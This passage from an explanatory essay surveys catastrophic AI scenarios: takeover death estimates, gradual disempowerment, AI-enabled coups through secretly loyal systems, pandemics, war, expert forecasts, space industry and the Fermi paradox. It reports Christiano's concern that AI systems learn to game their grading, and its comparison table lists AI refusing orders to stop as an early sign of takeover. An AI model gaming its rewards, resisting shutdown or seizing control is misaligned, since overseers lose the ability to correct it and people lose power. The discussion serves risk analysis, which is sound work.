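0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7

So there is about a 70 per cent chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. One commenter put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would reduce the combined chance to between 8 and 12 per cent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely the motive is to exist, which nobody knows how to measure.

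Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would benefit much from an AI that cared about them only slightly. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that even conservationists might remove painful parasites from nature if they could. Similarly, an AI with some fondness for people might keep an altered version of them. It might also grant people's wishes without safeguards, and someone could wish for everyone's destruction. These examples show that caring a little can go wrong in many ways, but not how often it would.

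In a race between AI systems, even a short delay could put one far behind. Suppose one of two rival systems pauses for a month to protect people. If both industries double every year, the pause leaves its industry about 6 per cent smaller than its rival's. With a doubling time of two weeks, its industry would be less than a quarter as large. Greenblatt lists such a race, along with impatience and simple mistakes, among the reasons why a slight motive to protect people might fail. People's survival might then depend on whether the systems could agree to slow down.

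Greenblatt combines these possibilities with deaths during the takeover itself and the small chance that an AI would actively want people dead. If misaligned AI takes over, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

He therefore expects about half of all people to die, though he calls the notes low-effort and highly speculative. Levin's 2026 response puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89 per cent, mainly because he thinks an AI strong enough to kill half of humanity would usually be able to kill everyone. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes survival as more likely, with people living well on a tiny share of resources but never regaining control.

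### When people lose their claim to resources

People can go without what they need because of depletion or dispossession. Depletion means there is too little for everyone, however people share it. In dispossession there is enough, but some people have no claim to it because they own too little, earn too little or have no government that will provide for them. The two are easy to confuse because a hungry family suffers in much the same way in either case.

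Famines show how different the causes can be. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen estimated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below its average for the previous five years. Around three million people died, many of them rural labourers whose wages had fallen far behind the price of rice. Some historians think Sen overestimated the harvest, but few attribute the famine to the harvest alone.

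Solar power could similarly make food unaffordable by driving up rents for farmland. If solar developers could pay half of their yearly revenue of $35,000 a hectare in rent, a wheat farmer would have to pay $17,500 to compete. An average hectare of wheat provides enough calories for about 13 people, so rent alone would add roughly $1,300 a year to the cost of each person's food. People the World Bank counts as extremely poor live on less than $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year, so they could starve before the land or the sunlight was used up. Cheap desert land would delay this, and governments could prevent it by protecting farmland or giving people money.

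#### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people might lose such protection without any sudden takeover. Ordinary people have influence because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, companies and governments can neglect people with fewer consequences for themselves. Culture could also drift away from human interests as AI systems produce more of it.

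In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might become richer while their share of wealth and power shrank. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer afford land, energy or materials, even in a growing economy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI displaces workers and people cannot pay for basic needs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that this displacement could be permanent, because AI might also do the new jobs that those workers would once have moved into.

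This hypothesis requires widespread automation, but the economy might have to double only a few times, or not at all. The best evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Binder notes that rulers funded by oil instead of taxes can ignore their people, and often do. He warns that full automation could put every country's rulers in the same position. Norway is a counterexample, since it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has shared much of the income.

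People's everyday use of AI provides weaker evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI system Claude for cases where the chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Losing influence over a government is a much larger and more lasting change, so the study shows at most that some people may willingly let a machine judge for them.

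The strongest objection to accounts of gradual disempowerment is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that these accounts describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops they describe make matters worse but never provoke strikes, new parties or bans. This is a real gap, although resistance could fail if strikers no longer had any work to withhold.

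*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the risk of gradual disempowerment at about a tenth of the risk from extreme concentration of power or misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might serve people better than making the decisions themselves. Shares, pensions and taxes on AI companies could give people an income without jobs, but only while somebody enforces their claims. Giving everyone an AI representative would not necessarily help, because rich people could afford more and faster ones, as a response to *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* notes.

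Dispossession would be much cheaper to prevent than depletion. If physical output grew a thousandfold, perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of it would give everyone a wealthy American's living standard, based on Binder's estimate of what that requires. Governments would have to establish people's right to that share while voters still had enough influence to demand it.

### Power in a few hands

A small group could also use AI to seize power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the most likely perpetrators, and warns that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

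*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders. These people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Forethought warns that AI could remove this check if leaders had an AI workforce loyal only to them, if someone built secret loyalties into AI systems, or if a few people had sole access to the most powerful systems.

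A coup might need little new industry, because the plotters could use existing weapons and computers. Holding a country without human police or soldiers would take more, because robots would have to replace them. The United States has about 700,000 police officers, roughly ten times the higher estimates of worldwide humanoid robot shipments in 2026. Surveillance and drones could reduce the number of robots needed, and some human police might cooperate.

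The plotters' main difficulty would be getting AI they can trust. If developers cannot control their systems, a ruler who relied on those systems might lose power too. A competing company could also have systems almost as strong. If a coup succeeded, the rulers might keep people comfortable, neglect them or build weapons. They could also restrain industrial growth for their own benefit.

### Pandemics and war

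An engineered pandemic wouldn't require a self-replicating factory, because pathogens copy themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists biological weapons among the dangers that rapid progress could bring. AI could allow more people to make a dangerous pathogen, which could then spread through an accident or an attack before doctors had a vaccine. Mirror bacteria would be an extreme example of such a pathogen.

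AI systems already have much of the relevant knowledge. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), a set of practical laboratory questions that specialists had found difficult, expert virologists answered 22 per cent correctly in their own areas. OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since surpassed, scored 44 per cent. However, answering questions is easier than doing the laboratory work, and AI can also help to design vaccines. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, but this was less than 3 per cent of the world's population. To cause extinction, an engineered disease would have to reach even the most isolated groups.

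War could begin if one country expected another to outgrow it. Binder calculates that if both economies doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. The weaker country might attack while it still had a chance, and the leader might strike first for fear of such an attack. Some German leaders in 1914 favoured an early war partly because they expected Russia to become too strong within a few years.

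Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggest that having twice a rival's output could be equivalent to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3 per cent a year doubles in about 30 years, which gives the same figure. But a larger economy does not always have a matching lead in technology. The American economy is about six times as large as Germany's, yet German technology is not generations behind.

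Nuclear deterrence is a stronger objection. A country that attacked a nuclear-armed rival would risk its own destruction, so it might accept second place. Deterrence would weaken if industrial growth produced missile defences good enough to stop retaliation, or if either side believed it soon would.

Speed could make mistakes more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

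This hypothesis requires only that leaders expect growth. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for upheaval caused by anticipating a technological singularity, whether or not one arrives. If leaders wrongly believed that a rival's economy was about to double every year, they might attack before either country had automated a steelworks.

A large nuclear war could cause something like the outcome in step 5 without exhausting any mineral. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. The estimate depends heavily on how much soot burning cities would produce, which scientists dispute.

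### What experts expect

Survey questions usually cover extinction or loss of control, and seldom resource depletion itself, so someone who expects robots to overheat the planet may give the same answer as someone who expects AI to kill people first.

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 people in late 2023. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 5 per cent. A narrower question, which counted only such outcomes caused by people failing to control AI, produced a higher median of 10 per cent, so small changes in wording evidently affect the answers a great deal.

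In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in each subject and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events, about risks up to 2100. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The table compares the median answers by cause.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
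|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 12% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Both groups thought AI was the most likely of these causes to lead to human extinction, although superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. These forecasts are old by the standards of AI, since participants made them before most people had used a chatbot.

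Individual researchers have given much higher figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in April 2024 that he thought the existential threat was above 50 per cent, though he had also suggested 10 per cent over 20 years as a reasonable number for governments. In August 2023 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave a range of 10 to 90 per cent. MIRI says its research leaders would put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent without an aggressive political response. These people have thought hard about the question, but they are not a representative sample.

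Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 per cent in his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*. He gave a further 9 per cent chance that most people would die during rapid change for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism.

More recently, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He is concerned that training rewards AI for high scores rather than real help, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Even if the whole economy began doubling every year today, it would be only eight times larger in three years, still too small to reach the limits on heat and land. If Christiano is right,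 people could lose control of AI long before machines exhausted the Earth's resources.

### The hypotheses compared

The doublings in this table start from today's economy, and the timings are rough.

| Hypothesis | Growth it needs | Likely timing | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Little to gain control; a self-sufficient industry to survive without people | Possibly before full automation | AI systems refuse orders to stop; machines run power stations and chip factories alone |
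| Death as a side effect of industry | Six to eight doublings | Years after full automation, or months with much faster methods | People can no longer halt construction; energy use doubles every year or faster |
| Gradual disempowerment | Widespread automation, perhaps a few doublings | Years to decades | Wages fall as a share of income; governments live on taxes from AI companies |
| Seizure of power by a few people | Little | Once AI can replace soldiers and officials | One group controls the strongest AI; military robots answer to one leader |
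| Engineered pandemic | None | Possible now, with the risk rising | More people can make dangerous pathogens; unexplained outbreaks |
| War over an industrial lead | None, if leaders expect growth | Before or during the first two doublings | Threats against chip factories or power stations; a sudden arms build-up |
| Exhaustion of the Earth's resources | Two doublings for cheap oil; about seven or eight for heat and land | Roughly 7 to 17 years after rapid growth begins, for heat and land | Solar farms replace crops; metal prices stay high despite new mines and substitutes |

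## Could growth level off, need less or leave the Earth?

A large machine economy might leave people unharmed if it needed much less from the Earth for each thing it made, moved most of its industry into space, or stopped growing in time.

### Producing more from less

Greater efficiency would not delay the heat limit for long. If output doubled every year, even a thousandfold gain would postpone the limit by only ten years. Computing might achieve this, but much of heavy industry can't. Separating iron from its ore takes at least about 7 gigajoules per tonne, whatever the method, and steelworks now use only about three times as much. Even perfectly efficient steelworks would therefore allow fewer than two extra doublings of steel output.

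Value can also grow without more material, as people spend more on better music, software or medical advice. Such growth could continue long after physical growth stopped, but it would slow if each improvement needed more computing and therefore more electricity.

In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) gives several reasons to expect that superintelligence would ease resource limits at first. With enough energy, its technology could recover metals that people have scattered in the environment. It could also imitate the useful properties of scarce plants and animals, and some machines could last longer. Nearly every shortage would then become a shortage of energy, which better technology would also ease.

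But Pueyo expects that faster growth could soon use up the gain. Waste heat would still set a limit, whether the energy came from fusion or from solar power beamed from space. Firms would also use their savings to expand, producing an extreme form of the rebound effect.

To explain why firms would keep expanding, Pueyo imagines a world in which AI serves firms perfectly and governments leave markets alone. The earnings that firms keep are

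RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

where F is output, L is labour, w is the wage, and K is capital, including intelligent machines. Firms pay households i for each unit of capital, lose δ to wear and tear, and pay net taxes of g. Because firms grow mainly by reinvesting what they keep, those that pay the least to workers, owners and governments outgrow the rest. In the extreme case, firms without human owners displace those that pay dividends, and the only customers left are other firms buying machines. Nobody would have to want the final products, and no programmer would have to give an AI the goal of endless growth.

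The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that governments do nothing. A state that taxed fast-growing firms, or shareholders who insisted on a dividend, would stop the mechanism. Pueyo also accepts that the whole economy might not grow as fast as possible even if each firm maximised its own growth. The model is more useful as a warning about competition between countries, since each government would have a reason to keep taxes low.

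Pueyo also doubts that growth in virtual goods would protect people. Bostrom suggested that in an astronomically rich economy even a tiny share of the income would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that a tiny share would buy very little if food stayed scarce and firms wanted the same land and energy. Pueyo is right about prices, but a large machine economy would have ample power to make food, so the outcome would depend on who controlled that power.

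Pueyo notes that when an ecosystem reaches its limits, its total production stagnates or declines, but species that process more information often replace those that process less. A machine economy could likewise stop growing in size while its machines became more capable.

### How much room is there in space?

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of it. Since 2.2 billion is roughly 2³¹, an economy that already used all the sunlight reaching the Earth could double 31 times before it needed the Sun's whole output. It would reach that point in about 700 years if it grew at 3 per cent a year, or in 31 years if it doubled every year. After that it would have to spread to other stars, where the speed of light would slow its growth.

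*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that an economy capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would have more than a billion times the energy people use today.

To keep the Earth cool, the industry would have to use this energy in space. Computing is the easiest activity to move because it only has to send data back to Earth. A steelworks in orbit would be less useful to people on the ground because they would have to bring the steel down.

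#### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun to plan such a move. On 25 November 2026 the American regulator, the FCC, licensed SpaceX to put up to a million data-centre satellites into orbit. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* reports that each would have an average computing load of 175 kilowatts. The full network would therefore use 175 gigawatts, which is about three times the average electricity use of all the data centres on Earth in 2025, but less than 1 per cent of the energy people use for all purposes.

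Almost none of this exists yet. The licence requires the first satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by November 2040. Elon Musk hopes to start launching in the third quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Google is still experimenting on a small scale. It launched a test satellite on 1 October 2026 for a year of trials (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*, 2026). The satellite carries four of Google's AI chips and about one kilowatt of solar panels, and it ran a small language model later that month. Engadget's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers* (2026) reports that it can operate for only 15 minutes at a time. Blue Origin has agreed to launch larger satellites for Google from early 2029, each with about as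 much computing capacity as one rack in a data centre.

Cost is the main obstacle. Google estimates that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram before orbital data centres could compete with the cost of powering those on the ground, which might happen in the mid-2030s. Cooling is also difficult because, with no air to carry heat away, satellites must radiate it from large panels. Radiation in space can corrupt the chips' calculations. Low orbit already contains more than 47,000 objects, Engadget reports, and another million satellites would increase the risk of a chain of collisions.

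These projects would move the use of electricity into space, but factories on Earth would still make the chips, panels and rockets, using the Earth's metal. Supplying as much power as the world uses now would take more than 100 million satellites of SpaceX's design. To relieve demand on the Earth's resources on a larger scale, machines in space would have to build most of their successors from material they found there.

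#### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, work out how machines might do this with the planet Mercury. They would turn its material into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, called a Dyson swarm after Freeman Dyson. Mercury gets intense sunlight, and about 70 per cent of it is metal. The main assumptions are:

- The first power comes from one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
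- Collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material into space, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram.
- Half the material is suitable for collectors, and it takes five years to process it and put the collectors into orbit.

The new collectors send power back to Mercury, so the machines can lift more material. In the calculation, Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of it disappears in the last four. If the final batch also took five years to process, the swarm would be complete after about 36 years. Its area would have doubled about 55 times, or once every seven or eight months.

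Processing time, rather than energy, sets this pace. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so a square metre of collector would provide 300 watts for lifting. A new square metre requires about 8 kilograms of raw material, half of it waste, which an existing square metre could lift in less than three days. The machines would spend nearly all the remaining time on processing. If processing took ten years instead of five, the whole project would take almost twice as long.

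The greatest weakness is that the calculation multiplies the collectors but not the mines, furnaces and launchers needed to produce them. These would have to multiply on a similar scale, on a hot planet, without regular supplies from Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg simply assume full automation, and expect people to develop self-replicating machines in the next few millennia. Their paper shows that such a project is compatible with known physics, but gives little evidence about when anyone could start it.

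Heat is another problem. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, singles out the dismantling of Mercury for criticism, and Armstrong and Sandberg themselves worry about how to cool the core. Lifting the whole planet against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If most of the work happened in four years, and waste heat equal to a tenth of the lifting energy stayed on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 4,000 °C to radiate that heat away. Iron boils below 3,000 °C. Keeping the surface near 700 °C would make the job take more than a thousand years.

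The machines would not need the whole planet. The calculation allows for collectors as heavy as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg think a film 500 times thinner, held up by struts, is more likely. The machines could also use asteroids. The asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, but if machines could turn half of it into the heavier collectors and move them to Mercury's distance from the Sun, the collectors would supply more than 40 billion times present energy use.

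#### Would the Earth be spared?

Industry in space might grow too late to help. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the swarm would take about 11 years to supply as much power as the world uses now. An economy on Earth that started growing at the same time and doubled every one to two years would double between 5 and 11 times in that period. It would reach the limits on heat and land after about seven or eight doublings, so it could pass them before the swarm supplied that much power.

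A company that built factories in space would also not necessarily have a reason to close its factories on Earth. High land prices would encourage it to build new ones elsewhere, but it would pay nothing for its waste heat unless governments intervened. Expanding into space would therefore make it cheaper to limit growth on Earth, but would not guarantee that companies did so.

A very large swarm could harm the Earth from a distance. If collectors inside the Earth's orbit caught all the sunlight, their waste heat could still warm the planet, but with infrared radiation, which plants cannot use to grow. A swarm that blocked 1 per cent of the light evenly would cool the surface by about 0.7 °C, according to the simple energy-balance equation. At the speed of the Mercury project, the swarm would block the rest in about four years, after fewer than seven more doublings.

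This would be easy to prevent, because collectors could turn edge-on whenever they passed between the Earth and the Sun. The gap would have to be much wider than the Earth because the Sun is a wide disc. At Mercury's distance it would be about 850,000 kilometres across, which is only one part in 74,000 of the swarm. As with other ways of sparing people, whoever controlled the swarm would have to want to do it.

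Even if the Earth stayed habitable, its people might lose most of their influence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the first country or company to take resources in space could come to dominate everyone else without fighting or making anyone poorer. Latecomers would still have to escape the Earth's gravity, which the leader would already have done. Moving into space would then keep the Earth's resources from running out, but it could make dispossession worse.

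### Choosing stability

Growth might also level off because a civilisation saw where it was heading. Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett develop this idea in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*. They take Bettencourt and colleagues' model of cities, in which crises become ever more frequent, and apply it to whole civilisations. They suggest that the internet is joining humanity into one virtual city, so the whole world may come to follow the same pattern.

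The time between crises is then proportional to

1/N^(β−1)

where N is the population at the start of each cycle and β measures how quickly social activity increases with size. If β is above 1, larger populations have less time to find the next innovation. Eventually the interval becomes shorter than the time it takes to innovate, and the civilisation collapses or falls back. Wong and Bartlett call this burnout. They think AI could bring it closer, because machines can exchange information without the limits of human attention, which might raise β.

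Wong and Bartlett write that a civilisation with β between 1 and 2 could in theory survive forever if it met every crisis in time, while one with β above 2 would face an end date. This holds if each cycle adds the same number of people. If each cycle doubled the population instead, a β of 1.15, the value for modern cities, would make each interval about 10 per cent shorter than the last. All the intervals together would then last only about ten times as long as the first, so even this β would lead to an end date.

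The alternative to burnout is "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation realises the danger early enough to act and deliberately puts stability and well-being ahead of growth. Wong and Bartlett offer three small precedents: the agreement to protect the ozone layer, the fall in the world's nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000, and the 1982 decision to stop commercial whaling. They also mention Bhutan, whose government pursues "Gross National Happiness" instead of output, but acknowledge that it may be a special case.

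These precedents show that countries can give up a particular harmful thing, but no country gave up economic growth, and the nuclear powers kept enough warheads to destroy one another. A limit on waste heat would be more like the ozone agreement than a general decision to stop growing would be, because it would restrict one measurable harm and leave countries free to grow in other ways.

The prediction of burnout is much weaker. Wong and Bartlett say there is no evidence for it yet. Their case assumes that the city model is correct, that social contact causes the rapid growth, that an online world behaves like a city, and that other civilisations would behave like one too. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, argue that a pattern found among cities need not hold for a whole civilisation. Wong and Bartlett cite abandoned cities such as Angkor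 and Babylon, but Jackson and Criado-Perez describe these as local collapses, after which other societies took over the people, knowledge and resources.

Jackson and Criado-Perez also argue that societies can learn from a crisis elsewhere and prepare for it, as many did after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Better government and research, perhaps with help from AI, could speed up this learning. They accept that governments often ignore researchers, as with climate change. Learning would also be harder in an industrial explosion, because the countries behind the leader might have only a year or two before they faced the same crisis.

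### Agreements to limit growth or share space

Pueyo favours degrowth, a movement that wants rich societies to use fewer resources and share them more equally. Pueyo argues that rules alone would not be enough, because competition would keep favouring firms that found ways round them. Pueyo instead wants customers and governments to reward firms that pay good wages and use few resources. One proposed tool is a "common good balance sheet", which scores each firm's social and environmental record. Pueyo hopes that even the rich would support the change, because automated firms could eventually do without them too.

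That would require most of the world to change its values before AI made it too late. If only some countries changed, firms in the others could outgrow theirs. A treaty limiting total heat or land use would require less change, and sharing resources in space might make it easier to accept, since countries could keep growing there.

Existing law leaves much of this open. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but countries disagree about whether a company may keep what it mines. American law has allowed this since 2015. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called for an international system to share such resources, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. One country can also make decisions about a shared region, as the United States did with the SpaceX licence. Live Trading News reports that Amazon, the satellite company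 Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse the licence, but the FCC rejected their objections and said it does not cap the number of satellites in similar orbits.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to settle the rules well before a race begins. If the law clearly banned exclusive grabs, other countries would be more likely to try to stop one while they still could. An early agreement might also be fairer, because countries that don't yet know who will lead have a reason to protect whoever comes last.

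Enforcement would be harder in space than on Earth. Telescopes could detect the heat of a large swarm, but a small factory on a distant asteroid would be easy to miss. If it started with a millionth of its rivals' capacity and doubled as fast as the Mercury project, it could match them in about 12 years, provided they did not grow. Nobody could catch a probe that had already left for another star at close to the speed of light.

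AI might make treaties easier to keep. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could build their automated armies to obey a treaty, or have a separate AI system enforce it. Each side would need to verify how the other's systems would behave, which nobody can yet do reliably. Such a treaty might also last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it.

### What can the empty sky tell us?

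If self-replicating machines could spread through space easily, somebody else might have built them already. People call the absence of any sign of other civilisations the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. In 1981 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that self-copying probes would have filled the galaxy by now, even if they multiplied slowly. Since nobody has seen one, he concluded that no other intelligent beings exist.

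Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that Tipler had underestimated how fast such probes would multiply. The descendants of a one-kilogram probe would outweigh all the stars in the galaxy after only about 136 doublings, although travel between the stars would slow their growth. They reasoned that a prudent civilisation would see the danger, never build such probes, and destroy any it found. Freitas thought both sides exaggerated what the probes would do, and that a more modest kind could be at work without our noticing.

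Prudence is a weak explanation if a single reckless civilisation could fill the galaxy. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) points out that explanations requiring every civilisation to behave alike share this problem. Prudent civilisations could counter a reckless one only if they found its probes early.

Armstrong and Sandberg make the silence more puzzling by extending the question to other galaxies. They calculate that a completed Dyson swarm could collect enough energy in six hours to launch probes towards every galaxy within reach at 80 per cent of the speed of light, if the self-copying machines weigh 30 grams. With 500-tonne machines it would take 11,400 years, still very short compared with the age of the galaxy. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies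 if they had set out two billion years ago.

Many explanations fit the silence:

- **Rarity:** intelligent life almost never evolves, so there is nobody to see.
- **Self-destruction:** civilisations die young. Stevens and colleagues include nuclear war, engineered diseases, pollution and grey goo among the possible causes, and *Deforestation and world population sustainability* connects the paradox with civilisations that consume their resources.
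- **Burnout or stability:** Wong and Bartlett expect civilisations either to collapse or to lose interest in expansion. They add that those close to burnout might be the easiest to detect, because they would be changing their planets so quickly.
- **Slow growth:** Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argued in 2009 that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any civilisation. The silence would then rule out only civilisations that kept growing exponentially, and slower ones could still be out there.
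- **Waiting:** Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that civilisations may be dormant until the universe gets colder. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, so patience could allow 10³⁰ times as much computation.
- **Fast expansion:** Robin Hanson and three colleagues proposed in 2021 that "grabby" civilisations spread at close to the speed of light and prevent new ones from arising in the space they take. We would see little warning, because their light would arrive only shortly before they did.

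Several of these hypotheses have problems. Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel argued against the waiting hypothesis. They said a civilisation would gain nothing by waiting for the universe to cool, because it could dispose of the by-products of computing in other ways today. The grabby model starts from the claim that humanity appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe. That claim depends on disputed assumptions about where life can evolve. The model also implies that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, even though we can't see them.

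We cannot tell from the silence which explanation is right, because nearly all of them predict it. Suppose someone gives a 25 per cent chance each to rarity, self-destruction, deliberate stability and widespread, visible expansion. Suppose also that the first three would certainly produce an empty sky, while the last would do so only one time in ten. On seeing an empty sky, this person should lower the chance of visible expansion to about 3 per cent and raise rarity, self-destruction and stability equally, to about 32 per cent each.

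The silence gives particularly little support to the idea that machines usually consume their home planet. Machines capable of that could probably spread to other planets and stars, and we might expect to see the effects. Civilisations that destroyed themselves before they could build such machines would explain the silence better.
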